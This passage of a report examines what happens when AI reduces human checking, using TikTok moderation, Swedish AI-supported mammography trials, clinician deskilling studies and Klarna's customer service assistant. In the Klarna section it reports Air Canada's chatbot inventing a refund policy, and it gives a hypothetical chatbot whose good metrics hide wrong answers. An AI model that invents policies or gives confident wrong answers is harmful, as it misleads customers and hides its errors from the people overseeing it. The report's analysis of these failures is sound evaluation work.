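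Several regulators have investigated TikTok for reasons other than the staffing cuts. The Irish media regulator opened investigations into possible breaches of online safety rules, and the Commission examined the app's addictive design. The Record's *UK investigates TikTok for alleged age-verification lapses, exposing kids to online harms* describes an investigation by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, into whether TikTok's age-checking software fails to recognise many children. Appeals miss this kind of error because a child whom the software takes for an adult has every reason not to report it, unlike an adult taken for a child, who will probably complain.

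Between April 2024 and July 2025, the German organization HateAid tracked how five platforms, including TikTok, handled 301 reported posts that it considered criminal. Because legal experts had assessed the posts, the posts worked somewhat like seeded errors. The study could show how a platform handles reports, but not how many illegal posts it would have found by itself. HateAid also did not design the study to compare moderation before and after the cuts.

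TikTok's cuts would have suited such a comparison because the company dismissed its Dutch team in 2024 and did not begin replacing its Berlin team until 2025. Native speakers could have judged random samples of public videos in Dutch and German before the first cut and again before the second. If harmful videos had become more common in Dutch but not in German, the loss of the Dutch team would have been a likely cause.

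The EU's database of moderation decisions cannot replace those samples. *Trading nuance for scale?*, an analysis of 439 million of its records, found that the database lacked language-specific data. The database also contains only platforms' decisions against content or accounts, so it would omit a harmful Dutch video that nobody acted on.

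## Swedish breast screening with fewer radiologist readings

Breast screening is a good place to test whether people can check less without missing more, because doctors usually diagnose a cancer that screening missed once it grows. TikTok's figures, by contrast, contain little information about the harmful videos it leaves up, because nobody has to report them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or to screening in which AI software determined how many radiologists would read each scan. In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and screening found more cancers than in the standard group.

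### Double reading and the cancers it misses

Most organized screening programmes in Europe use double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes how this works in Norway. Two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion). If either gives a score of 2 or more, radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. In 2024 they discussed 7.2% of examinations, recalled 3.2% of women and found cancer in 0.63%. Half of all readings took 25 seconds or less.

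Double reading still misses cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* defines an interval cancer as one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of the last scheduled one. The interval cancer rate is a nearly independent standard for judging screening, because the diagnosis enters a cancer registry regardless of what the screening clinic recorded.

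Not every interval cancer reflects a reading error, because some grow after the scan and others are not visible on it. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a reader could have spotted an estimated 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram.

### How MASAI divided the readings

In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each woman's scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. If each scan in the AI group had either one or two readings, a 44% cut in readings means that about 88%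 of them had only one.

The researchers checked for harm before the trial ended. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group. The final results are from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, and the raw counts are from ecancer.

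| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, so both groups had a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 versus 89), large (38 versus 48) or of a more aggressive type (43 versus 59).

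### How large an increase in misses the trial rules out

The trial was designed mainly to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than double reading. The researchers decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher, so they would call AI-supported reading "non-inferior" if the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of its rate to that of double reading lay below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which met this criterion.

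The method therefore narrowly passed. The best estimate is 12% fewer interval cancers, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, calls the trial a milestone and notes that the 12% reduction was not statistically significant. Headlines that credit AI with this reduction omit that caveat. The ASCO Post reports an absolute reduction of 0.21 interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. At the worst end of that range, a programme that screens 100,000 women would have 28 additional interval cancers.

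The 20% margin also leaves room for a much larger percentage rise in avoidable misses. If readers could have spotted 20% to 30% of the control group's 93 interval cancers, 19 to 28 were avoidable misses. A 20% rise in all interval cancers would mean about 19 more, so avoidable misses could have risen by two-thirds, or doubled, before the total exceeded the margin. There is no sign that this happened, since the best estimate is that misses fell. But to rule out a smaller deterioration, a programme would need a larger trial or a review of the earlier scans to see which cancers were visible.

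### More cancers found than misses avoided

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so its total was 420 cancers against 355 in the other group. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, and chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large. The AI most likely helped radiologists find cancers that would otherwise have surfaced more than two years later.

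Some of the extra cancers may never have harmed anyone. Stephen Duffy, a professor of cancer screening, raised this concern in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to interim safety analysis of randomised trial*. The interim results included more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which screening is thought to overdiagnose. The European panel is more reassuring, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the three published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

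About two-thirds of the rise in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening, and the rest came from having fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. The interval cancer rate is the better guide to whether fewer readings let more errors through.

### Why detection held up

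A radiologist still read every scan, and data from the Capital Region of Denmark show the benefit of that. Since November 2021, the same AI program has replaced one of the two readers there for scans it rates as low-risk, while two radiologists still read the rest. Vejborg (2026), in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, reports that by the end of 2022 radiologists had found 14 cancers among 53,438 low-risk scans. All 14 were new or had changed since the woman's last mammogram. The program had only the current image, but the radiologists could compare it with the earlier one, so they could catch mistakes the program made.

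To get that benefit, radiologists read about 3,800 low-risk scans for each cancer they found, which is about 64 hours of work at one minute a scan. They also recalled 215 women to find the 14 cancers, and Vejborg estimates that the tests for one recalled woman take as much time as 30 to 50 readings.

Most of the second readings that MASAI saved were of scans unlikely to show cancer. The Danish figures suggest how uneven the risk is. Screening there found cancer in 0.82% of women overall but in only 0.026% of the low-risk two-thirds, so the rate in the remaining third must have been about 2.4%. An hour of second reading is far more likely to catch a missed cancer in that third if the program ranks the scans correctly.

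The marks on the images may have helped too. MASAI changed the number of readers and gave them AI support at the same time, so its main results cannot separate the two effects. Lead researcher Kristina Lång explains in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) that the researchers are running the program on the control group's scans. They can then compare how radiologists with and without AI performed on scans with similar scores.

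The trial also had no group in which two radiologists read every scan with AI support. It shows that AI-supported screening with fewer readings did at least as well as the old system, but the second readings it dropped might have caught something. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish trial, two radiologists plus AI did better than conventional double reading, which supports this possibility. A health service that adopts AI can use the gain to find more cancers, save radiologists' time, or do some of both, as MASAI's approach did.

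### Criticisms and replies

The trial used one AI program and one type of mammography machine at four sites in one country, and its radiologists had moderate to high experience. For *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, Hall (2026) interviewed three American specialists who welcomed the results but had reservations. Wendie Berg noted that the trial covered only one round of screening, so it is unclear whether the benefits will last. Stamatia Destounis made a similar point about its 20-month duration. Amy Patel questioned whether the results apply to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, or to less experienced readers.

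Patel's points matter most for staffing. Where only one person reads each scan, any cut in readings leaves some scans with no human reader. The Swedish radiologists had also learned to read mammograms before AI came into use, so the trial cannot show how well someone trained on AI-marked images would do as the only reader, or whether the experienced readers will keep their skill.

Lång accepts that several of these questions are open. Her team plans to follow the next screening round, calculate the costs, and review the interval cancers to see which were visible on earlier scans. That review would help with the weakness of the 20% margin by separating avoidable misses from cancers that nobody could have seen. Jessie Gommers, the first author, told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", since at least one radiologist still reads each scan.

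Experts also disagree about how well AI works on dense breast tissue, which makes cancers harder to see. Ross Lawrenson, a professor of population health, warns in Science Media Centre's *AI may soon help read mammograms in NZ* that AI is less accurate in women with dense breasts. But in MASAI, the improvement in sensitivity was consistent across levels of density. Both can be true if dense tissue makes cancers harder to find with or without AI.

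The cardiologist Eric Topol thinks the evidence is already strong enough to act on. In *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I*, he suggests that it might now be unethical to leave a control group without AI support. He concedes that nobody has yet shown better survival, and that the programs in use in Hungary and Germany have not been tested as rigorously as Transpara. His argument supports adding AI to a radiologist's reading more strongly than it supports removing a radiologist.

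The MASAI trial tested Transpara version 1.7, but the Danish region has since moved to version 2.1. The newer version may well be better, but it could rank some scans differently and so change which ones get a second reader. Interval cancers would reveal a mistake slowly, because a region that screens 10,000 women a year would expect only about 18 of them at the control group's rate. A 20% rise would add three or four, which could easily be chance.

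### Programmes that have replaced a reader

Many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Some health services have gone further than MASAI by letting AI replace one of the two readers for every scan in a programme or age group.

Capio Sankt Göran, a hospital in Stockholm, reduced the number of radiologist readings in its breast screening in June 2023, after running the ScreenTrustCAD study. In the study, two radiologists and an AI program read the scans of each of 55,581 women. In *One AI, one radiologist*, Nicholls gives the results for each combination of readers.

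| Readers | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1,629 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1,556 |
| AI alone | 246 | 861 |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that both AI options met the trial's standard for non-inferiority in cancers found. This comparison is a weaker test than MASAI's because a cancer that every reader missed would not count against any of them. After the hospital made the change, its recall rate fell by 26% and its cancer detection rate rose by 12.2%, though this before-and-after comparison had no control group.

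The Danish results have the same limitation. In the first 11 months, radiologists did 33.5% fewer readings, while the share of women with a cancer found at screening rose from 0.70% to 0.82%. Some women in the later period had gone longer since their last scan, which gives cancers more time to grow. But detection also rose among women who had waited about two and a half years, from 0.64% to 0.96%. In February 2026, more than four years after the region began using AI, Vejborg listed the data on interval cancers as the next step, so the region could not yet report on misses.

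In New South Wales, Australia, software now replaces one of the two initial radiologists for all women having their first screening mammogram, according to *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage* (Rough, 2026). The staged rollout led to 20% fewer recalls. First-time screening is a sensible place to start because these women have no earlier mammogram for a radiologist to compare with the new one, and such comparisons caught the 14 Danish cancers. New Zealand plans to have AI do one of the two readings from early 2027.

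England is testing whether software can replace the second reader before adopting the change, in a study at 30 sites described in Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026). The study will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Because it will include more than six times as many women as MASAI, it could detect a much smaller rise in interval cancers if it follows the women for long enough.

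### Scans that no radiologist reads

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compared two ways of reading the scans of the same 31,301 women in a Spanish trial. In one, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, an AI program declared the low-risk scans normal without any radiologist reading them, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The second method cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women.

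Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5% of women. The strategy failed the trial's non-inferiority test for recalls. At the Danish estimate of 30 to 50 readings per recall, the extra tests would use up between a sixth and just over a quarter of the readings saved. Radiologists in the trial also read every scan in the standard way, so they could still catch a cancer that the program had missed. A clinic that adopted the strategy would not have those standard readings, and would learn of such a cancer only when it caused symptoms or appeared at a later screening.

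Results for AI as the only reader vary widely. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone recalled about half as many women as two radiologists did. In a Danish simulation on 114,421 earlier examinations, researchers set a different AI program to match the radiologists' sensitivity, and false alarms rose from 2,107 to 5,825. The result evidently depends on the program, the threshold for recalling a woman, and whether people review the cases the AI flags.

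### Where the saved time went

Reading screening mammograms takes up a small part of a breast radiologist's job. Hovda and colleagues calculated how much radiologist time Norway would save if AI replaced one of the two readers for every woman. The country's 16 breast centres had 70.7 full-time radiologist posts in 2024, and screen reading took up the equivalent of 6.5. Halving it would free about 3.3 posts, or 4.5% of the radiologists' total work. Even the largest centres would each save only about a third of a post, so no centre could cut a full-time job as a result.

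More recalls could cancel the time saved. Hovda and colleagues allow one minute for each reading and an hour for assessing each recalled woman, so one extra recall for every 60 women screened would be enough, raising the recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.9%.

The programmes have mostly used the time saved to relieve a shortage of radiologists. Radiologists at Capio Sankt Göran no longer work evenings and weekends to clear the backlog, and they spend more time on women with a diagnosis. Andreas Lauritzen, who studied the programme in Denmark's Capital Region, says in RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* that AI "reallocates their time to more pressing tasks". The Royal College of Radiologists warns in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that AI will not remove Britain's immediate need for more radiologists.

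Keeping the radiologists also gives a programme a reserve of readers. If Norway replaced one of the two readers of each mammogram with AI and later found a serious fault in the AI, restoring double reading would take about 4,100 extra hours a year, or about 43 hours for each of the 95 radiologists who read its mammograms in 2024. A country that had let those radiologists go would have to train new breast radiologists, which Sjödin (2025) notes takes many years in Sweden.

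## Whether clinicians who use AI daily can still catch errors alone

Radiologists who keep their jobs after a clinic adopts AI are a useful backup only if they can still read scans without it, which can't be determined from a staff list. The best-known test of whether doctors keep such skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Adenomas are easy to overlook, so some clinics use AI that marks suspected ones on the screen. In a randomized trial of 685 patients described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI raised the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

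### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had joined a trial in which the AI was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 that the doctors did without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

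The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and symptoms and for differences between doctors, the odds of finding one were still 31% lower (95% confidence interval 11% to 47% lower).

Many patients have no adenomas, so this rate is not the share of adenomas that doctors catch. If 40% of patients in each period had an adenoma, the share of those patients in whom doctors found one fell from 71% to 56%.

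The extra misses were probably small growths. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and they found cancer in six patients before and eight after. There were too few of these cases to rule out a modest change in how often doctors missed the most dangerous growths.

### Explanations other than lost skill

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, within weeks of the AI's arrival. The centres filled the free slots with patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study almost doubled, from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel or why more than a third of the patients had the procedure.

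The researchers could adjust for some differences between the earlier and later patients. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) thinks other differences between the patients probably remained.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they performed with AI, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. An earlier trial of the same device found that it increased detection by about 20% in relative terms, so the rate with AI should have been around 34% if nothing else had changed. Something seems to have lowered detection both with and without AI. It could be lost skill, hurried examinations or healthier patients.

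Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much so quickly for reasons unrelated to AI, but this argument counts just as much against the idea that AI eroded their skills. Their own explanation is closer to reduced effort, since they suggest that doctors who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when it is off. They also cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI.

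Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The rate dropped at all four centres, but it dropped most where it had started highest, at 39.7%, and an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three. Budzyń and colleagues described the study as "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about it, and called for rigorous trials.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

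| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. This range excludes a fall as large as the best estimate from Poland, but not a smaller one. The measure also leaves out polyps under 5 mm, and the Polish doctors' extra misses may have been among those.

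The two studies also tested different situations. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade after doctors stop using AI. The Polish situation is more relevant to a hospital whose AI suddenly fails, because the hospital's doctors would have been relying on the system the day before.

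A Japanese hospital tested something closer to that situation by installing AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies there and found no decline in adenoma detection in those done without AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI was installed improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the study covered one hospital, included no beginners and had developers of the AI on its team. Doctors may also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

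In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East raise a different worry about the Japanese data. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in groups of equal size, so the AI may have distracted them with trivial growths. The Japanese team answers in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, a size doctors would rarely overlook, so the patients in the two groups probably differed.

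Together, the three studies give little reason to think that experienced endoscopists permanently lose their skill after using AI, but they do not settle whether doctors do worse on days when they have to work without it.

### When the AI is wrong and the doctor agrees

A doctor who can read a scan well alone can still accept a wrong answer from AI. In the 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists often accepted wrong answers. Experience gave more protection in newer experiments.

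In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI and 23.3% with it. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, and the comparison covers false alarms, not missed aneurysms.

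*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared radiography students with qualified radiographers. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6% among the students and 4.3% among the radiographers.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested how a language model's estimates of breast cancer risk affected residents, doctors training as specialists. In malignant cases, misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents. Advanced residents, who had already trained in breast imaging, did about as well with misleading estimates as with correct ones.

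Experience matters partly because experienced readers are more often right when they disagree with the AI. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, consultants were right in 45% of their disagreements with the AI, senior residents in 37% and junior residents in 33%. If the consultants had always deferred to the AI, they would have corrected 174 of their own errors but accepted 145 of the AI's. A clinic that wants to avoid both kinds of error needs a way to settle disagreements other than always accepting the AI's reading.

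Deference may do little harm if the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without a current AI model. They abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in 12 observations, or 0.2%. In another 81 observations, they agreed with a wrong AI answer but had also been wrong without AI. More scepticism of the AI would not have been enough to fix these 81 errors, which were most of the errors the pathologists shared with the AI.

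The 0.2% figure depends on both how often the AI was wrong and how often pathologists gave in to its errors. If a software update made the AI wrong ten times as often and pathologists trusted it as much as before, about 2% of diagnoses would be made worse. Experiments that plant many wrong answers exaggerate the everyday harm, but they give a better idea of the harm after such an update.

### Trainees who may never learn to read alone

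Experienced doctors learned their trade before AI arrived. *Ontological deskilling* (2026), an article on theories of lost medical expertise, describes the concern that trainees lose chances to repeat tasks, get corrected and consolidate what they learned. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, uses the term "never-skilling" for what may happen when clinicians rely on AI before fully developing their core skills.

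In breast screening, for example, a trainee who would have read 3,000 mammograms might read 1,000 if AI cleared the low-risk two-thirds without a radiologist. The remaining scans would include more cancers per hundred, which is useful practice. But the trainee would see far fewer normal mammograms and might not learn how much healthy tissue varies. In the Swedish MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every scan, so that approach leaves more scans for trainees to learn from.

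AI can also conceal a gap in a trainee's skill. In the experiment with language-model risk estimates, early-stage residents who received a correct estimate chose the right next step for 92% of malignant cases, but they put only 44% of those cases in the right category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A department that checked only the decisions its residents made with AI might conclude from the 92% that they were nearly ready to work alone.

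The colonoscopy studies show a similar gap between performance and learning. Inexperienced endoscopists in Norway found more polyps while they had AI, but after it was removed they found about as many as they had before using it, once the researchers adjusted for differences in patients. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* reports that five trainees found adenomas in 51.5% of their colonoscopies with AI and 27.2% without. That is a large benefit for patients, but the figures come from only 114 colonoscopies and do not show that the trainees learned anything.

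There is some evidence that trainees can learn from AI. The Japanese team cites a retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues, which reported that trainees who used AI early in their training later did better colonoscopies. This is plausible, since a mark on the screen shows a trainee what to look for while it is visible. The Norwegian results are inconclusive on this question because some of the inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the final phase, one of them only 14. These doctors had also all done at least 100 before the study began, so they do not represent trainees who use AI from the first day.

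### Matching the remedy to the problem

To choose a remedy, a hospital has to know whether a doctor is deferring to the AI or lacks the skill. It could find out by giving the doctor the same cases with planted errors twice, some weeks apart, once with a wrong AI answer and once without AI. A doctor who misses the errors only when shown the AI's answer is deferring to it. If the doctor misses them both times, the doctor lacks the skill. Only earlier test results can show whether the doctor ever had it, so hospitals need to test their staff before they introduce AI.

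#### Deference

A common proposal is to have doctors record their own reading before they see the AI's. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents to reassess mammograms after seeing the AI's output and to explain any changes. They changed some ratings because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. Doctors who read first can therefore still defer to the AI afterwards, but the record of their first reading lets a colleague review the cases in which they changed their minds.

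Warnings and courses look less promising. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study from 2023, tried to change radiologists' attitudes to AI before they read mammograms, and found no significant difference in their errors. Radiologists with more experience of such software did no better than those with less. *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Using a second reader who never sees the AI's answer is safer, but it requires an extra reading.

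#### Lost skill

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "AI-off practice" in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Hospitals would schedule periods of routine work or simulation without AI, and would separately audit doctors' performance with and without it. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that practising a task less is not necessarily harmful to doctors when AI does it reliably, provided the hospital preserves the skills it would need if the AI failed.

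Doctors at the Polish centres were in effect already getting regular practice without AI. After the AI arrived, they did 47% of the colonoscopies in the study without it, and their adenoma detection rate still fell. Either the fall was not due to a lack of practice, or practice on almost half the cases was not enough. The first explanation seems more likely for doctors with so much experience, but a hospital would have to test its staff to know whether an occasional day without AI keeps them competent.

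#### Skill that never formed

Trainees who have not yet learned the task need teaching as well as occasional practice without AI. In a letter published with the one from van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend that trainee endoscopists have regular sessions without AI, structured tests of competence, and lessons on the growths that are hardest to recognise. Advanced residents did well in the breast imaging experiment, which suggests that dedicated training helps, although they were also further along in their careers.

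Trainees may not need to learn on current patients. Gan and Gan cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. A radiology department could build such exercises from old scans with known outcomes, including many ordinary ones that AI would now clear. It could also require trainees to pass a test on these scans before they start using AI, which would give it a baseline for checking whether they later lose the skill.

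## Klarna's replacement of customer service agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, handed most of its customer service chats to an AI assistant in early 2024. About a year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that too much emphasis on cost had led to "lower quality". A company that answers millions of customers' questions seldom has a record of the right answers to check against, so it learns of many mistakes only when somebody complains. There is no public count of the Klarna assistant's errors, which makes the case weaker evidence that replacing staff with AI fails than people often claim.

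### What the assistant took over

Klarna built the assistant on OpenAI's technology and announced the first results in February 2024, after a month of use. According to the press release, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in that month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna equated this to the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished in under two minutes, compared with 11 before, and were about as satisfied as with human agents. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%, which Klarna attributed to more accurate answers.

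Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a gain of $40 million. In a CBS News interview, *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, Siemiatkowski said this was the difference between what the company had planned to pay its customer service suppliers that year and what it now expected to pay. He also said Klarna had needed 3,000 agents on average and now needed a little more than 2,000.

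Those figures suggest that the assistant took the easier chats. It handled two-thirds of the conversations but did the work of only 700 agents, less than a quarter of the 3,000. If all 3,000 agents had worked only on chats, the average conversation left to people would have taken six or seven times as much work as one the assistant took over. The true ratio is lower if some agents answered phone calls or emails. Either way, comparing the assistant's two minutes with the earlier 11 exaggerates its speed advantage, because the 11 minutes included the hard cases.

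### Attrition, contractors and layoffs

Press accounts often merge three changes in Klarna's workforce. In 2022, before the assistant existed, the company laid off about 800 employees after investors became more cautious. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that none of them worked in customer service.

Klarna stopped hiring in late 2023 and let its own workforce shrink as people left. Fortune (2024) reported in December that the total wage bill was falling and that Siemiatkowski had promised the remaining employees faster pay rises from the savings. Klarna (2026) reported that headcount at the end of 2025 was 49% lower than three years earlier. That percentage covers employees in every department, so it does not measure how many customer service agents the assistant replaced.

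The agents mostly worked for outside suppliers. When Klarna needed fewer agents, it bought less service, and the suppliers could dismiss people or move them to other clients. CX Dive, a trade news site, writes that Klarna "laid off workers" when it adopted the assistant, but Siemiatkowski said at the time that the launch would not cause employee layoffs in the short term. Both could be partly right, since an agent dismissed by a supplier has been laid off, though not by Klarna.

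Whether the agents were contractors or employees matters little for catching errors, since a contractor who spends all day on Klarna's customers hears the same complaints as an employee would. But contractors may find it harder to get a warning to the right engineer, because it has to pass through their own employer first.

### How agents notice a fault

Suppose a shop's software stops sending a payment company its records of returned goods, so customers keep getting bills for items they have sent back. An agent who hears one such complaint may assume that the return parcel is late, but after three about the same shop, the agent will probably suspect a fault and tell a supervisor, who can ask an engineer to look. In this example of incidental detection, the agent may be the first person able to see the pattern, because each customer knows about only one bill.

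The chance of detecting the fault this way can fall much faster than the number of chats people handle. If the fault produces 600 chats in a month, spread at random among 3,000 agents, and an agent reports it after hearing about it three times, there is about a 97% chance that at least one agent will report it that month. If a chatbot answers 400 of those chats and the company keeps 2,300 agents, people still handle a third of the complaints, but the chance of a report drops to about 21%.

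If the chatbot passed all 600 complaints to the 2,300 agents, the chance would be over 99%, slightly better than before, because fewer people would share the same number of complaints. A smaller team can therefore be good at noticing faults if the chatbot passes it the right chats. But the chatbot may not pass on a complaint that looks routine. It might find the returns policy and tell the customer to allow two weeks, which is a plausible answer that gives no obvious reason to involve a person.

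A company could also use software to look for such patterns. It might well do better than the agents, because it can search all 2.3 million conversations, far more than any agent could read, for a shop whose name suddenly comes up more often. Somebody still has to decide what the software counts and read the results, and they must know the business well enough to tell a billing fault from a busy sale. Former agents would be good candidates for that job.

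### Why a chatbot's figures can look good when its answers are wrong

Companies commonly judge a chatbot by how many chats it closes without a person, how long the chats take and how customers rate them. None of these measures requires checking whether the answer was right. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot answers 1,000 customers and gives 100 of them wrong answers. Of the customers who leave believing they have an answer, one in five rates the chat, and all of those ratings are good.

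| What happened | Customers | Closed by the chatbot | Good ratings | Bad ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 900 | 900 | 180 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, customer believed it | 60 | 60 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, customer gave up | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong answer, customer asked for a person | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The chatbot closes 98% of the chats and 99% of its ratings are good, although only 90% of its answers are right. The 60 customers who believed a wrong answer raise both the closure rate and the share of good ratings. Their cases leave no record of an error, just as a harmful video on TikTok leaves none if no user reports it.

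Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy for a customer. The airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot did, but had to give the customer $880 back (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). A customer who reads that a refund is available has good reason to rate the chat highly. The customer would probably rate it lower after the airline refused to pay, but the survey would already be over.

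Handling time is also a poor guide to accuracy, since a wrong answer takes no longer to write than a right one. A chatbot that applies a general rule without checking the customer's account might even finish sooner.

Klarna's 25% drop in repeat inquiries is more informative, because many people who get a wrong answer come back. But customers who give up or believe the wrong answer don't, and others may call or write to the shop instead. The launch figures also covered only one month, and a customer who is wrongly told that a payment can wait may not discover the mistake until a late fee arrives.

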